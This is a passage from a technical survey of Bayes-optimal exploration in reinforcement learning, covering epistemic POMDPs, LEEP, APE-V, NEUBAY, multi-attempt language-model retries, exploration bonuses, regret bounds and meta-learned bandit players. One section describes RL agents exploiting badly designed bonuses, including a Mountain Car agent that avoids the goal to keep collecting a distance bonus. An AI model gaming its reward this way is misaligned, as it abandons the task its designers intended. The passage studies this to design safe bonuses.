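| Posterior sampling, updating after each guess | 0.90 |
| Process of elimination | 0.7 |

The figures for the two random rules ignore the limit of 20 guesses, which barely changes them.

If the agent gets only one guess, it should choose the most likely label, as an image classifier does. If it can keep guessing on the same image, the best policy changes, even though the images and what the agent knows about them are the same.

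Unlike in the tiger problem, the agent does not need to plan how to gather information in this task. The average-value rule and frozen-belief planning both rank guesses by their probability, so both carry out process of elimination if the agent updates its belief after each wrong guess. The DQN agent fails because its input does not include the guesses it has already made.

### The epistemic POMDP

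Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. Each episode begins with a draw of one environment M from the posterior P(M | D), where D is the evidence from training. The agent then acts in M until the episode ends, seeing the ordinary state s but not which environment it is in.

In the label task, M is a complete rule for assigning labels to pictures. Many such rules fit the 10,000 training pictures but disagree about a new one. The agent can see the new picture in full but doesn't know which rule is correct. The test is therefore the Bayes-adaptive process described earlier, with the posterior after training as its prior. The agent is scored on a single test episode, so it has little time to make up for early losses.

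By their Proposition 5.1, if the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time, given D, equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP, because both are the average of the policy's returns over P(M | D). The policy that is best in the epistemic POMDP is therefore Bayes-optimal for the test. However, nobody has a correct prior over environments for photographs of clothing.

According to their Remark 5.1, the Bayes-optimal policy usually depends on history, and the best memoryless policy is usually random. The earlier example of two states that look alike fits this pattern, as do process of elimination and the square-root rule.

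Ghosh and colleagues also describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which finds them 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows where they are. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every training map without error, so standard training favours the map. But if the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

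Looking through the windows is never the best strategy in a zoo whose map the robot can read, so it is another Bayes-optimal action that is best in no possible environment. The map still contains the full answer. If the robot knew how reliable its reading of each map was, it could follow the map when it could trust the reading and look through the windows otherwise.

### Randomness in the wrong places

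Random guessing kept the memoryless agent from failing in the label task. Many algorithms already encourage randomness through entropy regularization, a bonus for choosing actions unpredictably. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in a special case closely related to the label task, this bonus produces exactly the square-root rule for some belief. In general, it can fail badly because it does not depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

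Their counterexample is a tree of left and right turns. Suppose there are ten turns, and the exit is at the end of either the all-left or the all-right path, with equal probability. An agent that reaches a wrong end goes back to the start. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first turn and then keeps going the same way, so it needs two attempts on average. If it turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later turn, it needs about five. An agent that chooses at random at every turn needs 1,024.

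A deterministic policy finds the exit on its first attempt or never. The agent should therefore act randomly only at the first turn, but a general bonus for randomness rewards random actions at every turn.

### LEEP

In the same paper, Ghosh and colleagues proposed an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). They could not compute a posterior over environments for games with image input, so LEEP approximates one by resampling the training levels:

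1. It draws four sets of levels from the training levels, with replacement, so the sets overlap but differ.
2. It trains one policy on each set with PPO and adds a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy.
3. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

If three of the policies always guess "shirt" for a picture and the fourth always guesses "coat", the combined policy guesses each label half of the time. If all four always guess the same label, so does the combined policy. Its randomness therefore depends on how much the four policies disagree, which serves as a proxy for uncertainty.

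Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose games have computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, a dissertation by one of the paper's authors, gives the average returns on new levels after 25 million steps:

| Method | Maze | Heist | Bigfish | Dodgeball |
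|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.68 ± 0.33 |
| PPO with a recurrent encoder | 5.25 ± 0.5 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.74 ± 1.1 | 1.57 ± 0.3 |
| LEEP | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |

LEEP did clearly better on Maze and Heist. The paper also reports a significant gain on Dodgeball, but these figures do not show it. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of Maze, its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

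The middle row shows whether memory alone helps. The recurrent encoder predicts the training level from the episode so far, and the policy receives the encoder's summary as an extra input. The encoder predicted the level with more than 99% accuracy, but adding its summary did not raise returns on new levels. Rahme explains that the training levels are fully observed, so memory adds nothing during training. Similarly, an agent that can already label every training picture correctly makes no mistakes in training, so training doesn't teach it what to do after one.

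Part of LEEP's gain on Maze came from using several policies. Without the penalty for disagreement, it scored 5.78, about halfway between PPO and the full method. But on Bigfish, the version without the penalty scored 1.57, far below PPO. Larger ensembles also helped on Maze, where the return was 5.11 with one policy and 6.91 with eight, though the eight together took eight times as many training steps.

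LEEP's combined policy depends only on the current state, so in the label task it could at best approach the square-root rule, which has a loss of 1.90 in the example. It could not reach the loss of 0.7 that process of elimination achieves.

### Policies that adapt after training on fixed data

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) took the next step by giving the policy a belief. It applies the same argument to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more before it is put to use. Most offline methods are conservative, meaning they penalize actions the data do not cover.

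Suppose a driver learns from recorded trips through a city, nearly all on the main roads and a few on a side street that may be faster. A conservative driver stays on the main roads, while an adaptive driver can try the side street and turn back if it is blocked. A memoryless policy cannot do this in general. The paper's Theorem 4.1 states that the Bayes-optimal policy for offline learning is generally adaptive, and that the best memoryless policy can perform much worse.

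The APE-V algorithm trains several value functions, each representing one possible environment, and a policy that takes the state and a set of weights on those functions as input. The weights serve as the belief. Training covers many weightings, so the policy learns what to do under each. At test time, the weights start out equal. After each step, APE-V compares each function's prediction with the reward received plus that function's estimate for the next state, and lowers the weights of the functions whose predictions were further off.

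This avoids modelling the environment, but the weights, like BEN's beliefs about targets, cannot change in response to an observation that changes no predicted value.

The first test of APE-V was a walking version of the label task. An agent is in a room with four doors, and a photograph indicates which one is unlocked. A memoryless policy that misclassifies the photograph keeps pushing at the same locked door. APE-V moves on to another door, and it often succeeds even when only one of its value functions classifies the photograph correctly. It also tends to try nearby doors before likelier ones that are further away, which saves walking. Trying doors in order of probability is best only when they are all equally quick to try.

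On D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks that includes simulated running robots, APE-V's gains were small. It scored 90.3 against 87.9 for a strong conservative method on one dataset, but 98.5 against 101.8 on another. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that these datasets rarely fit several distinct explanations, so APE-V has little to adapt to.

### Would more training environments be enough?

One objection is that the problem comes from too little data. An agent that had seen every kind of picture would rarely be wrong, so repeating a guess would hardly matter. Ghosh and colleagues accept that the zookeeper in their example can learn to read the maps if it trains in enough zoos.

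They tested this on Procgen mazes in 2022. A method that ignored uncertainty solved 24% of new mazes after training on 200 mazes and 75% after training on 1,000. APE-V, which adapts, solved 31% and 79%. Training on five times as many mazes raised the first method's success rate by 51 percentage points, while adaptation added only 7 points with the smaller set and 4 with the larger one.

More data did not close the gap, though. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved over 90% of them but failed on at least a fifth of new ones. Both sets of mazes came from the same generator, which is the most favourable case for the objection.

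In the three-label example, if the agent's beliefs are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, repeating the first guess loses 0.2 points on average and process of elimination loses 0.015. The extra certainty reduces the difference from 9.3 points to less than 0.2, but repetition still loses more than ten times as much. Whether this matters depends on how bad the rare failures are.

Some uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind the agent collects. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset from a player who only ever pulled one of two slot machines. A million more pulls of that machine would give no information about the other. In the paper's experiment, a sufficiently conservative agent stayed with the familiar machine, which paid out half of the time. An agent trained on many guesses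 about the unfamiliar machine tried it briefly and then chose between the two. This agent did much better than the conservative one when the unfamiliar machine was the better of the two, and slightly worse when it was not.

The environment can also change after training. In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare a policy to keep improving after deployment. They note that existing benchmarks rarely measure this, and propose scoring agents over several episodes in a range of environments. They also present the opposing view that conservatism should come first, because value estimates for unfamiliar actions are often too high and high-stakes uses call for caution. They respond that some caution is compatible with adaptation, as long as the policy can still revise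 its choices.

### Tests on larger offline tasks

NEUBAY, the algorithm from the 2025 paper, tests the claim on a much larger scale than APE-V. It learns 100 models of the environment from the data and trains a recurrent policy on imagined experience from them, without penalizing unfamiliar actions. Each imagined episode uses a single model throughout, so the policy can learn to identify which one it is in. An episode ends early if the models' predictions differ too much.

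NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet on seven of 33 datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. Its average was lower than the best conservative method's on all four groups of tasks, with 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL's running robots and 28.8 against 64.9 on mazes that an ant-like robot has to cross. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of the 15 datasets with narrow coverage.

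Ni and colleagues also trained a version whose policy sees only the current state, which is a more direct test of whether history matters:

| Tasks | With history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots (12) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL running robots (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| Ant mazes (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero. History made a very large difference in the ant mazes and a modest one in two groups, but it did not help in NeoRL, whose data cover a narrower range of behaviour. The tests used a single true environment for each dataset, which limited the scope for adaptation. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by performance in the true environment, which is common practice but impossible for an agent that has only the data.

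Adding a penalty for uncertainty still helped in some cases, raising the score on one dataset for a hopping robot from 54.2 to 105.8. The results support the theory's claim that an adaptive policy can be better, but they don't show that training for adaptation is always better when the models and the optimization are imperfect.

### The same wrong answer from a language model

Language models offer a close parallel to the label task. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on mathematics questions, with a single attempt at each question. They then gave the models five attempts, asking them to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where a model failed all five times, it gave the same answer every time.

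Unlike the DQN agent, these models had their earlier answers in their input. Single-attempt training had never rewarded them for using that information, which fits Rahme's result that memory alone was not enough. The training also made the answers less varied. In one publicly available 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reduced the share of distinct answers over repeated attempts from 38.0% to 15.4%.

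Liu and colleagues then trained models on whole sequences of attempts. They gave smaller rewards for later successes and reduced the reward further for repeated answers. In five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this training raised the share of mathematics questions solved within five attempts by 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points. One model with 3 billion parameters went from 79.7% to 88.5%.

More recent models can often use feedback well, but some use it much better than others. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 frontier models on five independent attempts and on five successive attempts with feedback after each failure. On one benchmark of specialist reasoning, independent attempts solved at most about 14% of the tasks, while successive attempts solved up to 50%. On a set of programming tasks, feedback widened the gap between the best and worst models from 10.8 points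 to 51.7, so models with similar scores without feedback differed greatly in their ability to revise. Some models still resubmitted a failed attempt unchanged.

These gains reflect more than process of elimination. In the programming tasks, the feedback included details of the failed tests, which can reveal the expected output and so help a model work out the right answer, whereas the agent in the label task learns only that one label is wrong.

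## A long corridor with the reward at the end

An agent that guesses a wrong label finds out at once, but in other problems an agent learns nothing until it has made a long series of moves, none of which is useful by itself. Acting at random now and then was enough to test a slot machine, but it will almost never produce the whole series.

Suppose an agent starts each episode at the left end of a corridor and makes 20 moves, each left or right. It reaches the far end only if it moves right all 20 times. An agent that moves at random does this with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average. Each extra step doubles that number, so a corridor of 40 steps takes about a trillion episodes.

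An epsilon-greedy learner can be even slower. If moving right carries a small penalty, so that the learner's estimates favour left, then with ε = 0.1 it moves right one time in 20 and would need about 10²⁶ episodes to complete an unbroken run. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proves that on a chain of states, the regret of epsilon-greedy learners (their shortfall against an agent that knows the environment) grows exponentially with the number of states.

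### One deliberate trip

Now suppose the end of the corridor holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability, and the object stays the same for 100 episodes. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.0005, so the moves in a full trip add up to −0.01. The agent has all this as prior knowledge, but it doesn't know which object is there.

A single trip has an expected reward of −0.01, which is worse than staying at the start. But the first trip reveals what is at the end. If it is the treasure, the agent can collect 0.99 in each of the 99 remaining episodes, and if it is the bomb, the agent never goes back:

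−0.01 + 0.5 × 99 × 0.99 = 48.995

The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to go once and then make the right choice.

| Rule | Expected total over 100 episodes |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | 49.5 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 49.0 |
| Posterior sampling, one draw per episode | 48.5 |
| Frozen-belief planning | 0 |
| Posterior sampling, a new draw at every step | −0.05 |
| Random moves | −0.5 |
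| Average-value rule | −0.95 |

An agent that plans with a frozen belief never sets out, because under its present belief a trip loses 0.01. An agent that follows the average-value rule does set out. The rule assumes that the agent will know what is at the end before it gets there, so the first 19 moves seem worth taking for a possible treasure. At the last move there is no time left to find out, and opening the end has an average value of −0.0005, so the agent turns left in all 100 episodes.

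Posterior sampling, which did so badly with the tiger, loses only half a point here. In half of its draws the treasure is at the end, so the agent walks there and finds out whether it is. This works because going to the end is the best policy in one of the two environments, whereas listening for the tiger is best in neither. The agent must keep its draw for the whole episode. If it draws again at every step, it moves right only half of the time, and its chance of reaching the end falls back to one in a million.

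*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for accepting losses over several steps because the agent expects to learn something at the end. An agent that values each action only for what it reveals immediately does not explore deeply, and it would never leave the start of the corridor because the first 19 moves reveal nothing.

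### Carrying uncertainty back to the start

A model-free learner has no map on which to plan the trip, so its values at the start of the corridor have to reflect the uncertainty at the end. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed how to pass uncertainty backwards in the way Q-learning passes reward backwards. For a fixed policy π, the equation is

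u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′,a′), summed over s′ and a′

where P is the average transition probability under the belief and ν is the local uncertainty, meaning what the agent doesn't know about this one step. They prove that u is at least as large as the variance of the Q-value under the agent's belief.

Only the last move in the corridor has any local uncertainty. Its reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the variance is 1. Under the policy "always right", u is 1 for every move to the right, including the first. At the start, moving right has a mean value of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, while moving left has a value of exactly 0.

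The equation adds variances because adding standard deviations along a path overstates the uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare a single uncertain reward with a chain of H smaller ones that have the same total variance. The agent is equally uncertain about both, but a learner that gives each step a bonus equal to its standard deviation and sums the bonuses treats the chain as √H times as uncertain. With 20 steps, the factor is about 4.5, and the learner must try the chain 20 times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses are equal. In their ten-step experiment, such a learner took much longer to discover that the single reward was better.

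The agent adds random noise, scaled by √u, to the value of each action and takes the action with the highest total. Replacing epsilon-greedy exploration with this method improved DQN on 51 of 57 Atari games, a standard test for learning agents. If the agent draws new noise at every step, it would still fail in the corridor, for the same reason that posterior sampling does when it redraws at every step. The first move now looks attractive, but the agent also has to keep moving toward the reward for the next 19 moves.

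In the method of Osband and colleagues, the learner commits by drawing one complete value function at the start of each episode, from those that are plausible given its data, and following it to the end. It gets this function by adding random noise to the targets from past experience and fitting its values to them. The noise averages out where the learner has a lot of data, but where it has little, the fitted values vary from draw to draw. The learner fits the values backwards from the end of the episode, so this variation reaches the values at the start.

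*Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) fits several noisy versions of the value function and uses the highest estimate. On a 10 by 10 version of the corridor, called DeepSea, this did about as well as adding an explicit bonus for uncertainty.

Osband and colleagues say that their method is not generally Bayes-optimal, and that much more efficient exploration is possible in some problems with more complicated information. BootDQN, which explores in the same way, can reach the end of a corridor but never learned to listen in the grid.

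### What a regret bound promises

The other family of remedies is optimism. Jin, Bubeck and Allen-Zhu (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, gave Q-learning a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. All estimates start at the highest possible return, and each update adds a bonus b to the target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + V(s′) + b ]

In the simplest version, b is proportional to √(H³/t) up to a logarithmic factor, where H is the number of steps per episode and t is the number of times the agent has taken a in s. An action the agent has rarely tried keeps a high value, and that value spreads back to the states that lead to it.

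They prove that a refined version has a regret of order √(H³SAT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and T is the total number of steps. No model-based method can beat this bound by more than a factor of √H, again ignoring logarithms. Many researchers had suspected that model-free methods need far more experience than model-based ones, and this result settled the question.

*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) converts the bound into a number of episodes. After about H⁴SA/ε² episodes, a policy picked at random from those the learner has used is within ε of the best. In a corridor with 20 steps, 2 actions and 21 states (20 places and one for having strayed), H⁴SA is 6.7 million. For ε = 1, the bound therefore gives no useful guarantee before 6.7 million episodes, and random moves would probably have found the end by then. At 40 steps, the bound is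 210 million episodes, while random moves would need about a trillion. The number of episodes in the guarantee grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than the number random exploration needs, but the guarantee doesn't cover the first 100 episodes.

A learner that moved randomly for its first 100 episodes would still satisfy a bound of this kind, because those episodes add only a constant to its regret. In the corridor, it would have missed all the available reward.

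Low regret and Bayes-optimality can even require opposite actions. Suppose the bomb gives a reward of −200 instead of −1. The first trip now has an expected reward of −99.51, and knowing what is at the end is worth 49.005 over the other 99 episodes, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays at the start and earns 0. An optimistic agent that adds one standard deviation (100.5) to the mean values the trip at 0.99, so it goes, and it loses 50.5 on average. By the standards of regret theory the optimistic agent is better, because it hits the bomb at most once, while an agent that stays at the start may forgo 0.99 in every episode forever. With 203 or more episodes, going once is also Bayes-optimal. The bonus, like information-directed sampling, does not depend on how many episodes remain in which the agent can use what it learns.

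Osband and colleagues similarly criticize worst-case regret because designing for the worst environment in a set tends to produce agents that are too conservative in typical ones. Their own bound is on average regret under a prior, which is closer to the Bayesian standard, but it also limits only the order of growth of regret.

### When a bonus does harm

A designer can also reward the agent directly for exploring. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1.5 every time it reaches the end of the original corridor. If the bomb is there, each trip is worth 1.5 − 1 − 0.01 = 0.49 to the agent, so it goes 100 times and loses 101 real points. If the agent gets the bonus only on the first visit, it goes once, learns what is there and then chooses correctly.

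Lidayan and colleagues explain such cases by treating every bonus as a change to the rewards of the Bayes-adaptive process. They split the value of a situation into the value of opportunity, which is what the physical state would be worth under the initial beliefs, and the value of the information gathered since. A good bonus makes up for whichever part the learner underestimates. Their standard example of a bad bonus, which rewards something unrelated to either part, involves a television that changes channels at random. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what comes next will watch it forever, although it learns nothing it can use.

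They prove which bonuses are safe. Let φ(h) be any measure of how desirable a history is, for example the number of different states the agent has visited. A bonus of the form

F = γ φ(h′) − φ(h)

pays the agent for raising φ and charges it for letting φ fall. Added up over a lifetime with discounting, the terms cancel in pairs. If φ is bounded, only −φ(h₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the Bayes-optimal policy stays optimal. The converse also holds. For any bonus that does not have this form, there is some problem in which it makes a worse policy look best.

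This preserves the optimum for an algorithm that trains across many environments to find the Bayes-optimal policy. An ordinary learner in one environment needs a stronger condition, that φ is bounded and never decreases during training. The bonus then eventually runs out, leaving only the true reward.

Their experiments show both outcomes:

- In a problem with 100 levers, only one of which pays, a DQN agent with φ set to the number of different levers tried explored more and still settled on the right lever. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.
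- In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Rewarding its distance from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the greatest distance so far as φ helped it reach the goal sooner.

Similarly, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses for information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works, fade to zero as the agent learns. Bonuses for prediction error may not fade to zero, because they also respond to randomness in the environment.

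### Replacing the reward where it is uncertain

*EUBRL*, which appeared in December 2025, plans with a frozen belief but changes the reward. Most methods of this kind add a bonus to the expected reward, even where that expectation is based on almost no data. EUBRL fades it out instead:

r′ = (1 − P) r̄ + P E

Here r̄ is the expected reward under the belief, E is the epistemic uncertainty about the action, and P is E divided by its maximum. In unfamiliar places the agent pursues uncertainty and almost ignores its reward estimates, and in familiar ones it pursues reward.

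For a broad class of priors, the method's regret grows at the best possible rate over long enough periods, apart from logarithmic factors. Two small standard tasks show how it compares in the first 1,000 steps, with results averaged over 500 runs. Chain has five states and unreliable actions, and Loop has two predictable circuits, one of which gives more reward.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
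| Frozen-belief planning without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Bayesian Exploration Bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

Some form of uncertainty bonus recovers much of the reward that frozen-belief planning loses. EUBRL has a small advantage over other bonuses. On Chain, an older method with a variance bonus scored 3,465, which is well within the margin of error of EUBRL's score.

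The gap is wider in harder problems. On a version of DeepSea with random rewards and unreliable moves, EUBRL with a prior that encourages exploration solved every size tested in all 20 runs. Posterior sampling scaled poorly even on the deterministic version, probably because it sampled new environments too often. A new task, LazyChain, adds the option of doing nothing without penalty. That option made frozen-belief planning fail in the tiger game, but EUBRL still learned to walk to the better end of the chain.

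The method can also fail outright. The paper constructs a problem with two slot machines and a prior that is confident and wrong. The agent's uncertainty is so low from the start that it may keep playing the worse machine indefinitely.

### Rewards that depend on belief

Some formulations of partially observable problems include a reward for information in the objective. A ρ-POMDP adds a term ρ(b) to the ordinary reward that depends on the agent's belief, for example on how certain it is. Active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, has a similar objective. It scores a plan by its expected free energy, which combines how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences with how much information they should provide.

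*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) relates expected free energy to Bayes-optimal behaviour. In its usual form, expected free energy is equivalent to frozen-belief planning with a bonus for information. Wei proves a bound showing that the bonus can make up for part of what such planning loses. Expected free energy still only approximates the Bayes-optimal objective, and the bonus can also distract the agent from reward.

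In the corridor, finding out which of two equally likely objects is at the end gives the agent ln 2 = 0.693 nats (natural-log units) of information. An agent that counts each nat as one point of reward subtracts the trip's penalty of 0.01 points, values the trip at 0.683, and goes. This is correct with 100 episodes left, but the agent also goes with one episode left, when the information is worthless. If all rewards and penalties are a thousand times larger, the trip's penalty is 10 points while the information still counts for only 0.693, so the agent stays at the start and misses out on about 49,000 points.

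Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, nevertheless argue that the weight on information needs no tuning. They prove that, in problems where observing doesn't change the hidden state, minimizing expected free energy is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP that pays for information gain with a weight of exactly 1. Their agent does plan for how its belief will change, but only a few steps ahead. They compared it with a planner that has the same horizon and no payment for information, and with larger weights:

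| Task | No payment | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5.15 | 5.23 | 5.19 (weight 20) |
| Four machines, inspect before choosing | 5.65 | 6.27 | 3.78 (weight 100) |
| Rover testing eight rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspecting 8 parts for faults | −17.85 | −20.60 | −22.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspecting 16 parts for faults | −46.09 | −45.71 | −43.51 (weight 5) |

A weight of 1 on information is a reasonable default in these tasks, but it is not the best in all of them. When inspecting eight parts, it earned less than giving no reward for information, although it diagnosed 87.9% of the parts correctly, compared with 73.0%. A weight of 5 earned more than a weight of 1 in the rover task and when inspecting 16 parts. The proof also doesn't determine how much reward a unit of information is worth, because it takes the reward numbers as given and a designer can choose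 any scale for them.

The information bonus helps when the planner doesn't look far enough ahead to reach the rewards that the information makes possible. In the tiger game it looks six steps ahead, which is enough, so the bonus makes almost no difference. The bonus helps more with the four machines, where the planner looks only two steps ahead. If the planner considered how its beliefs could change all the way to the end of the problem, it would already be Bayes-optimal and would not need the bonus.

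*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) identifies a problem that no fixed weight on the information bonus can solve. After an agent has tried an action N times, its error in estimating the action's value is of order 1/√N, while the information it expects from another try is of order 1/N. At 100 tries, 1/√N is 0.1 and 1/N is 0.01. At 10,000 tries, they are 0.01 and 0.0001. The bonus soon becomes too small to correct an unlucky estimate. In a problem with four states, two actions and two steps per episode, an agent whose bonus is raw information gain has at least a 1 in 24 chance of playing the best action only a limited number of times, however long it continues. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

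A bonus equal to the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of possible values, restores a regret of order √T. The square root is needed because information gain behaves like a variance, and the bonus should behave like a standard deviation. Even then, with a fixed reward the guarantee is no better than the one for bonuses based on visit counts.

Information gain has an advantage when the goal keeps changing in response to what the agent has seen. Kandemir and Çelikok consider an adversary that looks at the agent's data before choosing the next reward. If an optimistic method's bonus covers only the errors that matter for the current goal, its regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The corrected information bonus covers errors in the whole prediction of what happens next, so it remains valid for every goal, and the agent's regret stays of order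 √T.

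## Recurrent networks trained on many slot machines

A designer can also encourage exploration by changing the training instead of adding bonuses to the reward. A neural network plays a very large number of short games, each with different machines, and has a memory that lasts for one game. This approach is called memory-based meta-learning, or meta-reinforcement learning when the network chooses actions, and it is the strongest known case of model-free training that ends in Bayes-optimal behaviour.

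Training on the earlier two-pull problem, with one machine known to pay 0.55 and one new machine, would go like this:

1. The computer draws the new machine's payout at random between 0 and 1 and resets the network's memory to a fixed starting value.
2. The network plays both pulls. Before the second, it receives its first choice and the result, updates its memory, and outputs a probability for each machine.
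3. After a batch of such games, a policy-gradient method raises the probabilities of choices made in games that earned more than expected, and lowers the others.

The weights change only in the third step. After training they stay fixed, and the network keeps what it learns about a particular machine in its memory. It is not given the payout or Bayes' rule. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* treats RL², an algorithm that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, as the first landmark of this approach.

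### Why the training average is the Bayesian objective

Let π be a policy that takes the history as input, and let G(π, M) be its total reward in one game in environment M. Over N training games, the network's average is

(1/N) Σ G(π, Mₙ), with each Mₙ drawn from p(M)

As the number N of sampled tasks grows, the average return across them approaches Σ p(M) V^π(M), the expected return under the prior p, which a Bayes-optimal policy maximizes by definition. Meta-training therefore maximizes a sampled version of the Bayesian objective, with the training distribution as the prior. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make this argument in general form in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

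The posterior arises in the same way. In a million games that start with the new machine, the first pull wins in about half. Machines that pay out often are over-represented in those games, so the second pull wins in about two thirds of them. This frequency in the network's training data matches the probability that Bayes' rule gives after one win.

The memory needs to store only how many wins and losses each machine has produced, not their order. With two unknown machines and 20 pulls, a player can face about 367 billion different histories, but only 8,855 different combinations of these counts. Ortega and colleagues describe the ideal memory as a system that moves between such combinations, so that a win followed by a loss on one machine leads to the same combination as a loss followed by a win.

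They also give a version that learns values instead of a policy. The network outputs q(h,a) for each action, and training reduces the squared error

[ r + q(h′,a′) − q(h,a) ]²

The agent starts by choosing at random and gradually shifts towards the actions with the highest values. This is close to ordinary Q-learning, except that the history replaces the state.

A third version trains the network to copy an expert who knows the environment. This produces posterior sampling rather than Bayes-optimal play, because the network learns to choose each action with the probability that the expert would choose it, given what the network has seen. In the tiger game, the network would never listen, because the expert already knows where the tiger is and has no need to.

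Training a recurrent network on many slot machines does not guarantee that it learns the Bayes-optimal strategy. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian solution, and training must converge fully. Large networks can usually meet the first condition. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues knew of no theorem guaranteeing the second, only of experiments in which it held.

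### Networks against exact solutions

The best-known of those experiments come from Mikulik and colleagues, who chose tasks small enough to solve exactly. In ten prediction tasks, the network predicts each of 20 random draws, such as coin tosses, before seeing it. In four bandit tasks, it makes 20 pulls on two machines with unknown payouts. The benchmarks were the exact Bayesian predictor for the prediction tasks and a player who follows the Gittins index for the bandit tasks.

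The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the benchmarks. Mikulik and colleagues compared probabilities in the prediction tasks and total reward in the bandit tasks, because several bandit policies can be equally good. Networks trained on 20 steps also coped with 30. Ten networks trained from different starting weights behaved differently at first, then approached the same Bayes-optimal behaviour.

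With only 20 pulls, the index rule may be slightly suboptimal, but the networks still learned from reward alone to explore about as well as a rule that took theorists decades to find.

### What the memory contains

Two players can make the same choices for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. A bandit network's memory holds 512 numbers, while the Bayesian player needs four counts for win-or-nothing machines. The researchers reduced the 512 numbers to the four combinations that varied most, then trained one small network to translate these into the counts and another to translate back. They gave both players the same pulls and results, then checked whether the translated memory matched the other player's memory and led to equally good choices.

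Translating the network's memory into counts worked well on both checks. Translating counts into the network's memory was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network's memory keeps distinctions that don't matter, for example between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The Bayesian player has one state for both sequences, so a translator can't tell from that state which of the network's two memory states to produce.

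The check on choices matters most, because a network's memory can contain the counts without the network using them. Even an untrained network's memory translated well into the counts. A large random network ends up in a different state after almost every history, and a good translator can work out the counts from that state.

To test the effect of limited memory, Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that received only a window of the last few steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. In some tasks, a window as long as the game recovered almost all of the lost performance, but in others performance levelled off.

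With two machines whose win probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a player who remembers only the last pull can stay after a win and switch after a loss. This earns an average of 0.591 per pull in the long run. Random play earns 0.5, and a player with full memory approaches 0.667.

### When information has to be bought

Every pull in these bandits can win something, so they do not test whether a network will learn to take an action that only provides information. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the analysis on harder tasks, including the tiger problem. RL² came close to the Bayes-optimal return when the tiger stayed in place, but fell short when the tiger could move between steps and hearing was unreliable.

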